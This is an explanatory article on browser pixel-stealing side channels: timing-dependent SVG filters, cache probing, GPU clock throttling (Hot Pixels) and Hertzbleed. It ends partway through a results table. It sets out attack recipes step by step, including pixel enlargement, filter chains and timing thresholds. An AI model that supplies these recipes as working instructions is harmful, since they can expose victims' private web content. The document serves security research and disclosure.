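# Stealing pixels through GPU compression and clock scaling, and what it implies for data processed by AI

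## How browsers protect pixels and how hardware can reveal them

A side channel is a measurable by-product of a computation, such as time, power or memory traffic, that reveals something about the data. In pixel stealing, a malicious web page uses a side channel to infer the colours of pixels that it may display but may not read, and pieces together a username or a private message from them. Browser makers have dealt with working attacks since 2011, mostly by rewriting software. In 2023 two research teams showed that the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that draws the screen, can leak colours by itself. *Hot Pixels* (Taneja, Kim and colleagues, 2023) exploited clock speeds that vary with the data, while a second attack, GPU.zip, exploited compression that the hardware applies without any instruction from software. GPUs also do most of the computing for AI models, so similar attacks might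 expose the prompts, images and documents that people give to AI systems.

### Displaying a page without reading it

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a page from one site reading content that belongs to another. According to *Same Origin Policy* from W3C, the web's main standards body, one origin (roughly, one website) may send information to another but may not receive any. A page can still display maps, videos and comment boxes from other sites through an iframe, a frame that shows one web page inside another. Aboukhadijeh's slides for a Stanford course give an example in which a script adds an iframe showing a Stanford site to its own page. The browser allows this but blocks the next line of code, which tries to change the background colour inside the frame.

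When a page loads another site in an iframe, browsers have traditionally sent that site the cookies that identify the user. The site then responds within the user's session, as PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains, so a frame on an attacker's page can contain the victim's profile or inbox. Site owners can stop other sites from framing their pages by setting X-Frame-Options or frame-ancestors in their response headers, as web.dev's *Same origin policy* recommends. *Pixel Thief* (O'Connell, Aben Sour and colleagues, 2024) reports that most sites still do not. Since June 2022, Firefox's Total Cookie Protection has withheld the user's cookies from framed sites, so the frame shows only what a logged-out visitor would see.

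The weak point is the SVG filter, a visual effect such as a blur or blend that the browser applies to an element after drawing it and before showing it. *SVG clickjacking* (lyra.horse, 2025) lists filter elements that load an image, move pixels, thicken light or dark areas, and combine two images arithmetically. A page can chain these filters and apply them to any of its content, including an iframe. The browser sends the result to the screen but never to the page's scripts, so in principle the same-origin policy holds.

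In October 2011, Adam Barth asked the developers of WebKit, the engine inside Safari, how they would prevent timing attacks that extract image data from programmable effects. Jackson (2011), in *Security problems with CSS shaders*, replied that such effects should not apply across origins. *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing* (Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2012 draft of the W3C standard that would have given a filter a blank image in place of another site's frame. Firefox's developers opposed this, and one of them objected in Mozilla's bug thread, *SVG Filter Timing Attack*, that a ban would be a nightmare for page authors and hard to secure fully. The developers kept filters available on frames and tried to make them safe.

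### The recipe for stealing a pixel

A filter that takes longer on white than on black turns the clock into a colour sensor. Stone (2013), in *Pixel Perfect Timing Attacks with HTML5*, worked out a procedure that later attacks kept almost unchanged:

1. Load the victim's page in an iframe and crop the view to a single pixel.
2. Apply a threshold filter that turns the pixel fully black or fully white.
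3. Enlarge it, typically to a square of 100 or 200 pixels a side.
4. Run a filter whose cost depends on the colour.
5. Time how long the browser takes to draw the frame.
6. Compare that time with a threshold learned from known pixels, then move to the next pixel.

The attacker enlarges the pixel to make its processing time measurable. A browser function called requestAnimationFrame notifies a page just before each new frame, up to 60 times a second. The attacker uses these notifications as a clock, but they are delayed only when work takes longer than the 16 milliseconds between frames. Processing tens of thousands of copies of one pixel exceeds that limit.

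Because timings differ between computers, the attacking page first calibrates by timing black and white squares of its own. Andrysco and colleagues set the threshold at the midpoint of the two averages, T = (t_black + t_white) / 2, and classified each unknown pixel as black or white according to which side of T its time fell on. Noise from other programs causes errors, which an attacker can reduce by timing each pixel several times.

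An attacker who reads only one bit per frame can still recover text, because this does not require the full picture. If the attacker knows the font and the position of the text, a few well-chosen pixels are enough to identify each character. Stone's program picked a pixel that half of the candidate characters fill, read it, discarded the half that did not match, and repeated. Identifying one of the sixteen hexadecimal characters this way takes four readings, and identifying one from an alphabet of N characters takes about log₂ N. His demonstration read roughly one hexadecimal character per second. The method also works on links, which browsers colour differently once the user has visited them, so it reveals browsing history without an iframe.

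### Ten years of attacks and repairs

In Firefox's source code, Stone found that the running time of the feMorphology filter depends on an image's colours. The filter slides a window across the image and outputs the darkest pixel in the window. The code stored the position of the darkest pixel so far, so it only had to check the newest column while that pixel stayed inside the window. Once the pixel dropped out, the code had to scan the whole window again. For a picture of 320 by 240 pixels and a radius of 15, Stone counted 1,152,000 comparisons in the best case and 17,280,000 in the worst. The filter took 35 milliseconds on a flat black image and 124 milliseconds on an image of random noise.

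An enlarged pixel is flat whether it is black or white, so the code could take its shortcut in both cases. Stone therefore multiplied the enlarged pixel by a noise image first. Black has a value of zero, so a black pixel stayed flat, while a white pixel left the noise intact. The code could now take its shortcut only when the pixel was black, so the time it took depended on the pixel's colour.

Stone reported the flaw in December 2011, and the Mozilla thread shows that attempts to fix it fell short for over a year. A developer removed the shortcut in March 2012. The filter then took almost three seconds to process a small square that had previously taken tens of milliseconds, and the attack still worked, with a gap of about 500 milliseconds between the two cases. The innermost loop still contained a branch, an if-statement that updated the stored value only when it met a more extreme pixel.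 Rewriting the branch was not enough, because compilers kept producing machine code with a measurable timing difference. The fix that shipped in Firefox 22, in mid-2013, calculated the minimum or maximum without a branch. Stone could find no timing difference left in that filter, but said he expected to find some in others.

Kotcher, Pei and colleagues (2013), in *Cross-origin pixel stealing*, independently developed the same kind of attack. They enlarged a pixel to fill the screen, transformed it repeatedly and recorded the browser's frame rate. Black and white pixels produced different frame rates on half of the set-ups they tried, though reading a pixel accurately could take up to 20 seconds. They could also use frame rates to distinguish a logged-in user's home page from a login page, because the two pages have different structures. They wrote that the root cause of the difference between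 black and white was unclear. O'Connell and colleagues later listed this attack under filter optimisations, which is plausible, but Kotcher and colleagues had not established that cause.

Code without branches can still leak pixels through its timing, because a single instruction can take longer on some numbers than on others. Andrysco and colleagues used subnormals, floating-point numbers so close to zero that processors of the time handled them with a slower method. On an Intel Core i7, multiplying two normal numbers took 4 clock cycles, but multiplying with a subnormal input took more than 200. The team used a filter that multiplies neighbouring pixels by a small grid of numbers, and set every number in the grid to 10⁻⁴². For a black pixel, the processor multiplied zero by a subnormal, which quickly gave zero, whereas for a white pixel the result was itself subnormal and slow to compute.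 The timing differed even though both colours used the same instructions and memory locations.

The extra cycles for one multiplication take less than a ten-millionth of a second. Over a square of 200 by 200 copies, they added up to about 25 milliseconds in 64-bit Firefox. That delay was long enough to read a checkerboard of 2,304 pixels in a little over two minutes, with no more than about ten mistakes on average. The best rate was around 16 pixels per second.

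Firefox 28 replaced the vulnerable filter code, and Mozilla's developers had long hoped that moving filters to the GPU would close the leak altogether. One of them, Benoit Jacob, saw no particular reason to believe that GPUs would run in constant time when CPUs did not. The CPU fixes were also incomplete. In *On the effectiveness of mitigations against floating-point timing channels*, Kohlbrenner and Shacham (2017) stole pixels from Chrome, Firefox and Safari. Firefox had converted many filters to integer arithmetic but left a lighting filter in floating point, which they used to read black-and-white images at 17 milliseconds per pixel with over 99 per cent accuracy. That is close to the fastest possible rate for a method that gets one answer per frame. *Benchmarking Tools* reports that Firefox 52, Safari 10.1.2 and Chromium 60 fixed these particular attacks.

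### Constant-time code and the cache

Cryptographers already dealt with this problem by writing constant-time code, whose instructions and memory accesses do not depend on secret data. To write it, a programmer must keep secrets out of branch conditions, memory addresses, and the inputs of instructions whose duration varies. Stone's attack used a branch, and the attack by Andrysco and colleagues used a variable-time instruction.

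The web standard moved in this direction. W3C's *Filter Effects Module Level 1*, for instance, permits an optimisation of feMorphology but requires browsers to omit it if it raises privacy concerns. Andrysco and colleagues doubted that browser makers could make filters truly constant-time. Instructions that are safe on one processor are unsafe on another, so such filters might need hand-written machine code for each model, and browsers compete on speed. They preferred the blank picture of the 2012 draft. O'Connell and colleagues knew of no browser maker that had adopted full constant-time programming for filters, and their own attack exploited memory addresses, which were still unprotected.

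The attack targeted feComponentTransfer, a filter that recolours an image. For each colour channel, Firefox prepared a table of 256 one-byte entries and used the pixel's value as the position to look up, so a black pixel used the first entry and a white pixel the last. Each lookup takes the same steps, but it leaves a trace in the cache, the small, fast on-chip memory that keeps recently used data. Caches store data in 64-byte lines, so a table spans four lines, and lookups for black and white pixels touch different ones.

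To see which cache line the filter had touched, the attacker filled the corresponding part of the cache with its own data, waited, and read that data back. A slow read meant that the filter had pushed some of the data out. The attacking code ran alongside the filter and did not have to wait for the frame to finish, so it could collect many pixels per frame. O'Connell and colleagues reached 267 pixels per second with a median error rate of about 10 per cent, or 16 per second with 1 per cent, and recovered the username of a logged-in Wikipedia account.

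The attack required an Intel processor with a particular cache design, at least one click from the victim, and between six and twenty-one minutes to find the right part of the cache. It also worked only when the main processor ran the filter. In Firefox the team could force this by adding a blur that had no GPU version, but in Chrome the attack worked only on computers where the browser avoids the GPU. Constant-time code would have stopped it, because a filter that computed the new colour, or read every entry of the table each time, would have left the same trace for black and white. But when the work appeared in 2024, the two attacks of the previous year had already shown that constant-time code does not always protect pixels.

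### Memory, power and clock speed

A discrete GPU is a separate processor with its own memory. An integrated GPU sits on the same chip as the main processor and shares its memory. On some chips the two also share the last-level cache, the largest on-chip store of recently used data. Data that does not fit in the caches must move to and from main memory, or DRAM, and heavy DRAM traffic can slow down anything else using that memory. With an integrated GPU, this includes programs running on the main processor, so one program's graphics work can affect another program's timing.

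Power is a second shared resource. Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) continually adjusts a chip's voltage and clock speed to keep it within power and heat limits. When the chip reaches a limit, it throttles, meaning it lowers its clock speed. Taneja and colleagues distinguish throttling that limits power consumption from throttling that prevents overheating. In a thin laptop without a fan, heat is often the tighter limit. A program can detect either kind of throttling without access to the chip's sensors, because its own work takes longer.

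A digital circuit uses energy when its wires switch between 0 and 1, so its energy use depends on the data it processes. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bit positions in which they differ, which is also the number of switches when one value replaces the other on the same wires. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of ones in it, which equals the number of switches when the wires start from all zeros.

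In the usual format, a pixel has eight bits each for red, green and blue. White is 255 in all three, which makes 24 ones, and black has none. When white follows black on the same wires, 24 bits switch, but when black follows black, none do. These counts depend on the format. White stored as the 32-bit floating-point number 1.0 has seven ones per channel, and black still has none. Experiments would have to show whether the number of ones or the number of bits that switch better predicts a given chip's power. One pixel makes no visible difference, but the recipe already produces tens of thousands of copies of the same colour and filters them repeatedly.

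Every software fix since 2012 had relied on the assumption that if a program's steps don't depend on a secret, its running time doesn't either. That is a reasonable aim for clock cycles, but a page measures time in seconds, and a computation of N cycles at clock frequency f takes t = N / f. Three billion cycles take one second at 3.0 gigahertz and 34 milliseconds longer at 2.9. If white pixels make the chip draw more power and throttle sooner, t depends on the colour even though N does not. Memory traffic can also break the assumption, because hardware that compresses data automatically can move fewer bytes for one image than for another while the program runs exactly the same instructions.

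## Hot Pixels: how data changes a GPU's clock speed, power and temperature

Before building a browser attack that exploits throttling, Taneja and colleagues measured whether the data a chip processes changes its clock speed. They ran short test programs on three integrated GPUs (in Apple's M1 and M2 and an Intel laptop chip) and two discrete cards (AMD's Radeon RX 6600 and Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3060). During each run, they read the clock speed, power and temperature from the chip's own sensors. They also ran similar tests on the main processors of MacBooks and Android phones.

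### One quantity at its limit, two that vary

The power that a digital circuit spends on switching is roughly

P = a · C · V² · f

where a is the share of wires that switch in a clock cycle, C is their capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch them), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. The data affects a. When a rises, either the chip draws more power and gets hotter, or it lowers V and f to compensate. DVFS lowers them together, because the chip moves between preset pairs of voltage and frequency. The M1's GPU has six of these settings, from 396 to 1,278 megahertz, and the Nvidia card has 227.

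Taneja and colleagues sort devices by the limit they reach under heavy load:

- A frequency-constrained device runs at its highest clock speed and still has power and cooling to spare. The clock stays constant, and the work shows up in power and temperature.
- A power-constrained device reaches its power limit and throttles. The work shows up in frequency and temperature.
- A thermally constrained device reaches its temperature limit and throttles. The work shows up in frequency and power.

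The class depends on the cooling as well as the chip. To show this, the team ran two kernels on the M1's GPU in four set-ups. A kernel, in this sense, is a small program that a GPU runs on many numbers at once. One kernel repeatedly divided a million floating-point numbers, and the other multiplied them. These are the average readings for each:

| M1 set-up | Temperature, divide / multiply (°C) | Clock, divide / multiply (GHz) | Power, divide / multiply (W) |
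|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air, no fan | 92 / 92 | 0.89 / 0.96 | 5.1 / 5.4 |
| MacBook Air on a cooling pad | 97 / 97 | 1.12 / 1.20 | 9.3 / 9.6 |
| MacBook Pro, with fans | 89 / 86 | 1.28 / 1.28 | 12.1 / 10.7 |
| Mac mini, larger fans | 64 / 59 | 1.28 / 1.28 | 11.9 / 10.5 |

In the fanless laptop, both kernels settled at the same temperature, and division ran about 7 per cent slower than multiplication. The cooling pad raised both clock speeds, but the proportional gap stayed about the same. With fans, clock speed no longer distinguished the two kernels, but division drew 1.4 watts more and ran three to five degrees hotter.

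Division needs more power than multiplication at the same clock speed, but on the MacBook Air it drew less because the chip lowered its clock speed more during division. Someone who sees only power readings therefore needs to know which limit the device has reached to interpret them.

The formula does not fully explain the thermally constrained case. If heat spread evenly through the chip, two kernels at the same temperature would draw the same power. On the M1's main processor the discrepancy was much larger: at about 91 °C, integer addition drew 14.0 watts and floating-point addition drew 10.9. Taneja and colleagues hypothesize that some instructions concentrate their heat in a small part of the chip, so that part reaches the limit while total power is still low, but they say the exact cause is uncertain.

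The two discrete cards reached different limits. The RX 6600 stayed close to 100 watts and changed its clock speed with the operation: about 2.5 gigahertz for additions and floating-point multiplication, 2.35 for floating-point division, 2.25 for integer multiplication and 2.16 for integer division. The RTX 3060 settled at 1.905 gigahertz for every kernel, so its power and temperature varied instead. Taneja and colleagues say in their preprint that both cards ran with "aggressive cooling profiles", and the cards stayed below about 66 °C. In a hot or dusty case, the same cards might well be limited by temperature.

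Clock speed can also vary in devices with fans. The Intel chip was in a ThinkPad with active cooling, but its GPU kept switching between two frequencies, presumably to stay below 100 °C. The researchers could still tell division from multiplication because division ran at a slightly lower frequency and had higher power peaks.

A power-constrained device reaches a steady state almost immediately, but a thermally constrained one first has to heat up, so an observer has to wait longer. Starting from idle, the M1's main processor took 300 to 3,000 seconds to begin throttling, depending on the instruction.

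### Changing the data and nothing else

Division and multiplication use different circuits, so telling them apart does not prove that the data matters. The simplest test of the data's effect was a loop on the main processor that added a constant to a number. The constant was 0 in one version, so the number never changed, and 1 in the other, so bits flipped on every pass. On the MacBook Air, adding 1 lowered the average clock from 2.88 to 2.85 gigahertz. On the MacBook Pro, which has a fan, adding 1 raised the temperature from 74.3 to 75.2 °C but the power by only 0.03 watts.

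A Google Pixel 6 Pro phone leaked the constant through how soon it throttled. It began to throttle after 180 seconds when adding 1 and after 290 seconds when adding 0, although both loops settled at 2.7 gigahertz. Over 70 runs, throttling consistently started earlier for the loop that added 1. The time a device takes to start throttling can therefore depend on the data even when its final clock speed does not.

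For GPUs, the team designed a kernel that varies the Hamming distance in small steps. It starts with the 32-bit value 0x0000FFFF, which has sixteen zeros followed by sixteen ones. It shifts this value left by s places, then right by s places, which restores the original. Take s = 4:

1. The left shift turns 0x0000FFFF into 0x000FFFF0. The four lowest bits change from 1 to 0, and the four bits just above the block of ones change from 0 to 1, so 8 bits differ.
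2. The right shift turns 0x000FFFF0 back into 0x0000FFFF, and the same 8 bits change back.
3. One round trip therefore flips 16 bits.

Shifting the value by s places flips 2s bits, and shifting it back flips another 2s, for a total of 4s. As s goes from 0 to 16, the total goes from 0 to 64, while the GPU executes the same two instructions. The value always contains sixteen ones, so its Hamming weight is constant.

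A second kernel varied the Hamming weight. It computed the bitwise AND of a value with itself thousands of times, getting the same value back each time. The 33 values tested ranged from 0 (no ones) to 0xFFFFFFFF (32 ones). Since the inputs and output never change during a run, the Hamming distance between successive values is zero.

For each setting, the researchers waited for a steady state and averaged the sensor readings over 20 seconds. They then calculated correlation coefficients from these averages. A coefficient of 1 means that the averages lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 means that they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 means that they show no linear trend.

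| GPU | Limit reached | Frequency (distance / weight) | Power (distance / weight) | Temperature (distance / weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1, MacBook Air | temperature | −0.951 / −0.961 | −0.971 / −0.963 | none reported |
| AMD RX 6600 | power, about 100 W | −0.994 / −0.982 | 0.663 / 0.985 | 0.798 / 0.740 |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 | clock, about 1.9 GHz | constant | 0.964 / 0.878 | 0.914 / 0.716 |

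The results mostly follow the three classes. More bit flips or more ones in the data slowed the M1 and the AMD card, while the Nvidia card kept its clock speed and drew more power. Trends on the M2's GPU were similar to those on the M1.

The mechanism is less certain on the M1 than on the AMD card, whose power sat near a known limit. Taneja and colleagues attribute the M1's throttling to heat, but their graphs show its GPU at roughly 65 to 73 °C in these tests, well below the 92 °C it reached when dividing and multiplying. The temperature limit may have applied to another part of the laptop, such as the case. That would not undermine the finding that the M1's clock speed depends on the data.

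Tests on the M1's main processor show more precisely which bit flips affect clock frequency. Varying only the distance between a shift's input and its own output had no clear effect. The distance between successive outputs correlated with frequency at −0.974, and the distance between successive inputs at −0.972. Varying both together gave a correlation of −0.99 and about twice the range of clock speeds. This fits the idea that replacing one value with another on the same wires uses energy. The GPU kernel cannot separate these effects, because the output of each shift is the input of the next.

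Hamming weight clearly affected all the GPUs in the table but had no visible effect on the M1's main processor. The team guesses that the difference inside the processor's arithmetic circuits was too small to change the clock. Hot Pixels does not explain why the number of ones matters on a GPU when the same value repeats. One possibility is that the wires return to zero, or carry other data, between uses. The kernels also ran with compiler optimisation off, which can add memory writes, so some of the effect could come from moving the value rather than from the AND operation.

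The sensitivity of GPUs to Hamming weight suits pixel stealing, in which the GPU processes one black or white value over and over.

### Strong correlations, small differences

On the AMD card, power correlated with Hamming weight at 0.985, although it varied only between 97.5 and 98.1 watts, a range of 0.6 per cent. The correlation can be high despite this narrow range because it measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. The temperature rose by 0.3 °C. The card held its power almost constant, as a power-constrained device should, but the small remaining variation still followed the data.

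The other differences are also small, even between the most extreme inputs. The AMD card's clock fell by roughly 2 per cent from the lowest to the highest Hamming distance, and by about the same for Hamming weight. The M1's GPU slowed by about 5 per cent for Hamming weight but by less than 1 per cent for Hamming distance. The Nvidia card's power rose by about 3 watts from a base of more than 100. Switching from addition to integer division lowered the AMD card's clock by about 14 per cent, so a change in the mix of instructions can easily hide the effect of a change in the data.

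The experiments establish cause and effect, because the researchers chose the data, kept the instructions the same, and saw the clock or the power change steadily across many settings. One weakness is that the shift test also changes the number s, which is an input to the instruction. On the main processor, varying s without varying the successive values had no clear effect, so s is unlikely to explain the results there, but the researchers did not run this control on the GPUs.

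A looped kernel also makes the effect unusually easy to observe. Every processing unit does the same operation on the same value, nothing else competes for power, and the team averages many seconds of readings. Ordinary data contains a mix of values, which hides the effect. A random 32-bit value has 16 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, but the average over a million such values has a standard deviation of only 0.0028. On the AMD card, going from 0 to 32 ones lowered the clock by about 60 megahertz, or roughly 2 megahertz per additional one. If the relationship is a straight line, the clock speeds for two such sets of a million values would typically differ by several kilohertz out of 2.5 gigahertz, which is too little to detect through the noise of a normal computer.

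Real data is rarely random, however. A mostly blank image contains far more identical values than a photograph, and a table full of zeros has a low average Hamming weight. Properties like these could survive the averaging, and measurements of matrix multiplication on data-centre GPUs have tested this more directly. An observer would still learn only a property of the data, not the data itself. Even a perfect reading of the Hamming weight would not distinguish between the about 601 million 32-bit values that contain exactly sixteen ones.

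The signal can also be too weak to use. In *Uncovering Software-Based Power Side-Channel Attacks on Apple M1/M2 Systems*, Chawla, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for leaks from the main processor of an M2 MacBook Air while it encrypted data with AES, a standard cipher. They found the signal from thermal throttling too noisy for any realistic attack. They then made the processor throttle without overheating by switching on the laptop's low-power mode, which caps it at 4 watts. In this mode, the running time did not depend on the data. The researchers, who work at Intel, suspect that the laptop applies the cap to an estimate of power and not to the actual power. If so, the data still affects the actual power but not the clock speed, because the circuit that controls throttling cannot detect the effect.

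### Which sensors an ordinary program can read

The measurements above came from sensor readings, and operating systems differ in who may see them. Taneja and colleagues found that programs without special privileges could read clock frequency on every platform they considered. Power and temperature depended on the manufacturer:

- On Macs, an ordinary program could read both power and temperature, through a system library called IOReport.
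- On Google's phones, an ordinary program could read power, but temperature required special privileges.
- For Nvidia cards, the team used the company's own monitoring tool, nvidia-smi. The manual from NVIDIA requires administrator rights to change clocks or power limits but states no such requirement for reading power, temperature or clocks.
- For AMD cards on Linux, the driver presents its readings as files. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *GPU Power/Thermal Controls and Monitoring*, these include temperature in thousandths of a degree, power in microwatts and clock speed in hertz. Another file shows whether the chip is throttling. The documentation mentions no special privileges for reading them.

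For the Intel GPU, the researchers took all three readings from a Linux utility called intel-gpu-tools.

Power readings given in microwatts are not necessarily measured that finely, and some readings may not be measurements at all. Chawla and colleagues tested IOReport's energy figure for the M2's main processor. They encrypted blocks of all zeros, all ones and random bits, then compared the readings using a statistical test in which a score above 4.5 counts as a real difference. No pair scored higher than 2.7. They suspect that Apple calculates the figure from how busy the cores are, in which case it could not depend on the data.

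This matters for Hot Pixels because its M1 power readings also came from IOReport. If software estimates power from clock speed and load, the power reading will fall whenever the clock speed falls, and the M1's two correlations describe the same leak. The GPU's power reading seems to reflect more than clock speed and load, since it differed by 1.4 watts between division and multiplication at the same clock speed. But this shows only that the reading depends on the instruction, not that it depends on the data. The M1's frequency readings are therefore better evidence of data dependence than its power readings. The results for the AMD and Nvidia cards do not rely on Apple's figures.

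Macs also have power readings that clearly depend on data. Chawla and colleagues found several in the System Management Controller, a co-processor that handles power and heat. For the most reliable one, the difference between all zeros and all ones scored about 21 in the same test. Using a million readings from it, an ordinary program recovered 6 of the 16 bytes of an AES key and came close on another 6.

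After PLATYPUS, an earlier attack that used the energy counters on Intel and AMD processors, both companies stopped ordinary Linux programs from reading those counters. Intel also added random noise to the readings. Apple confirmed the finding by Chawla and colleagues in June 2023 but proposed no further action. Docs.rs' *macmon 0.8.2* describes a current monitoring tool that can still read a Mac GPU's power and temperature without administrator rights.

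### Recognising websites from GPU activity

Taneja and colleagues call this open access on Macs "a huge security problem" and demonstrated that it can be used for website fingerprinting, which means working out which site someone is visiting from indirect evidence. Loading a page makes the GPU work in short bursts whose timing and size differ from site to site. A program running on the same Mac can record these bursts by sampling the GPU's clock speed and power.

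In this leak, the readings show when the GPU is busy and how hard it is working. The leak does not require heavy load, throttling or any effect of individual bits. During the test, the clock mostly jumped between 0 and 700 megahertz, and power stayed at or below about 120 milliwatts, around 1 per cent of what the division kernel drew on the same type of computer.

The researchers started from a list of the 500 most popular websites. They removed offensive sites, sites that showed little more than a login form and regional versions of the same site, then kept the top 100 that remained. These included Google, Wikipedia, several banks and a US health agency. An automated copy of Chrome opened each site for 15 seconds on an M1 Mac mini while another program recorded the GPU's clock speed and power. The team trained a small neural network on nine-tenths of the recordings and tested it on the rest.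 Eight hours later they made new recordings on an M1 MacBook Air, which they had not used for training.

| Correct site is among the network's | Mac mini (training machine) | MacBook Air, 8 hours later | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| first guess | 51% | 27% | 1% |
| first two guesses | 62% | 37% | 2% |
| first five guesses | 76% | 49% | 5% |

The network's first guess was right far more often than chance on both machines, so an attacker can train it on one computer and use it on another. But accuracy fell by almost half. Taneja and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the websites and to the two machines' different power and cooling. Both the time and the machine changed between tests, so the results can't separate their effects.

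The task was also easier than real surveillance. The network only had to choose among 100 sites from its training data, each opened on its own for a fixed time. A real user might visit any of millions of pages, keep several tabs open or watch a video in the background. The attacker needs a program installed on the victim's computer, because a web page cannot read these sensors.

Similar leaks exist on other devices. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures (2025)* describes website fingerprinting through Intel's energy counters. It also describes an Android app that identified which other app was in use from voltage and current readings taken only twice a second. Operating systems could prevent this kind of spying by denying ordinary programs access to the sensors, but throttling would still show up in running times.

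## Hot Pixels and Hertzbleed: reading pixels through rendering time

An attacker who cannot read a chip's sensors can still time its work. In *Hertzbleed* (2022), Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues used such timing to extract secret keys over a network from a computer with an Intel processor, and found that AMD's Ryzen processors had the same weakness. In 2023 two teams independently used the effect to steal pixels: the Hot Pixels team, and a team made up mostly of the Hertzbleed researchers, who published *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2023).

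### How Hertzbleed turned power into time

Some processors can draw far more power than they are rated to sustain. Slides for a later talk, *Hertzbleed*, give the example of Intel's i7-8700, which can draw 120 watts but is rated for 65. DVFS lets such a chip exceed its rating briefly, then lowers the clock speed until power returns to the rated level. After that, work that needs more energy per cycle runs at a lower clock speed.

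Wang and colleagues recorded this on an i7-9700, another 65-watt chip. When every core ran a mix of integer and floating-point arithmetic, the clock stayed at 4.5 gigahertz for about 8 seconds and then alternated between 3.9 and 4.0. Integer arithmetic alone needs less power, so the clock stayed at 4.5 for about 10 seconds and then alternated between 4.0 and 4.1.

Data had a similar effect. A loop that kept shifting the same 64-bit value alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 gigahertz, and the more ones the value contained, the more time the chip spent at 4.3. Hamming weight and Hamming distance had separate effects that added together, and the position of the ones also mattered.

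The clock responds to average power over millions of cycles, so one secret bit has no visible effect unless it changes a long stretch of computation. The Hertzbleed team found such a case in SIKE, a method for exchanging encryption keys that cryptographers had designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack recovers a server's secret key one bit at a time:

1. The attacker already knows the first few bits of the key. They construct a message that will produce a zero partway through the server's calculation if the next bit differs from the one before it.
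2. If the zero appears, every later step also produces zeros.
3. Working on zeros takes less power, so the server's clock speeds up and the reply arrives sooner.
4. The attacker sends the message many times, times the replies and works out the bit.

The server executes the same instructions in both cases. For the last 20 bits of the key, the median times differed by less than 1 per cent. The attack still recovered the full key from Cloudflare's version of SIKE in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89 hours. It failed on two older Intel processors that drop to their base frequency, the guaranteed speed without boost, as soon as a second core is active. Those chips never reached the power limit, which fits the explanation.

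Cryptographers have since abandoned SIKE because of an unrelated mathematical flaw. The 2023 follow-up paper described slower attacks on two other systems. Getting a signing key from BearSSL, a library with very careful constant-time code, would have taken over 200 days of measurements. Recovering one message encrypted with Classic McEliece took 17.5 days. Pixel stealing is easier because the attacker can fill a large area with copies of the secret and process it as many times as they like.

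### Which chip slows down

In Hot Pixels, the GPU throttles and the attacker times its work. In the 2023 Hertzbleed attack, the GPU keeps its clock speed but the CPU slows down. An integrated GPU shares a power limit with the CPU cores, so when the GPU draws more power, less remains for the cores.

Wang and colleagues first showed this outside the browser, on an i7-8700. They made its integrated GPU repeatedly multiply 1 by either 1 or a 64-bit value made entirely of ones, while all the processor cores ran a fixed matrix calculation. With the all-ones value, the GPU drew more power and the cores ran more slowly, although the GPU's clock did not change.

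For the browser attack, the team enlarged the target pixel to a square of 2,000 by 2,000 and combined it with an image of random noise. If p is the pixel's value (0 for black, 1 for white) and n is a value from the noise image, the filter computes

0.98 · p · n + 0.01 · n

A black pixel turns the noise n into 0.01n, which is almost black everywhere. A white pixel gives 0.99n, which is nearly the original noise, so the data contains more ones and more bits flip. A chain of blur filters then processes the result repeatedly. Stone used noise in the same way in 2013, but he needed it to trigger a slow path in the code. In this attack, each frame took about 61.2 milliseconds for either colour.

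Because the frame time did not reveal the pixel's colour, the attacker measured the processor's speed instead. One script kept every processor core busy with multiplication, which pushed the chip to its power limit. Another counted upwards in a loop until the browser's millisecond timer changed, saved the count and started again. It reached roughly 13,000 per millisecond, and fewer when the hidden pixel was white. The difference was small, and the team imitated it in a separate test by comparing the processor at 88 and 90 per cent of its maximum frequency.

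Making filters take equal time would not stop this attack, because the attacker never times the filter. The attack requires an integrated GPU, but Hot Pixels also works on discrete cards, which have their own power limits.

### From a pixel's colour to a longer frame

The Hot Pixels attack in Chrome follows the recipe of earlier pixel attacks but replaces the slow filter with one that makes the GPU throttle:

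1. With the enlarged pixel filling the browser window, the script applies a stack of filters that multiply each pixel's colour values by a matrix and blur the result several times. Taneja and colleagues show blurs of increasing width in their conference slides. Together the filters load the GPU until it reaches its power or temperature limit.
2. White has more ones than black, so the GPU uses more energy per cycle on white and has to run at a lower frequency.
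3. Each frame takes slightly longer, and the script times 200 to 400 frames before it classifies the pixel.

The attack needs this many frames because browsers round their timestamps. In one test on the AMD RX 6600, 250 frames took about 7.6 seconds, or 30 milliseconds each. If rendering white lowered the clock speed by 1 per cent, a single frame would take only 0.3 milliseconds longer, but all 250 would take about 75 milliseconds longer.

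To check that clock speed was responsible, Taneja and colleagues repeated the timing at a constant frequency. They fixed the RX 6600's frequency several steps below its maximum. Apple offers no such control, so for the M1 they compared a MacBook Air with a Mac mini, which has enough cooling to stay at top speed. They also modified the browser to report precise times. On both GPUs, the timing gap between black and white disappeared when the frequency was constant. The same test on the M1's main processor, using Safari, gave the same result.

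The control supports the throttling explanation, but both comparisons are imperfect. The M1 test used two different computers. In the paper's graphs, the RX 6600 took about 6.0 seconds to render the 250 frames at the fixed frequency, a fifth less than at default settings. Fixing the clock below its maximum should not make the card faster unless the clock ran even lower at default settings, or fixing it changed something else, such as the memory speed. The paper does not explain the speedup.

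### Slow readings and many mistakes

Taneja and colleagues used the attack to copy a black-and-white picture of the Chrome logo on seven devices. An accuracy figure can be misleading here, because random guessing already gets half the pixels right if black and white are equally common. The last column below converts accuracy into information per pixel, using the standard formula for a yes-or-no reading that is correct with probability p:

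I = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

This gives 0 bits for random guessing and 1 bit for perfect readings. It assumes that the two colours are equally common and equally likely to be misread.

| GPU | Seconds per pixel | Accuracy | Information per pixel (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Radeon RX 6600 | 8.1 | 94.0% | 0.67 |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060 | 8.7 | 75.4% | 0.20 |
| Google Pixel 6 Pro | 9.6 | 81.8% | 0.32 |
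| OnePlus 10 Pro | 18.9 | 70.0% | 0.12 |
| Apple M2, MacBook Air | 20.8 | 67.0% | 0.09 |
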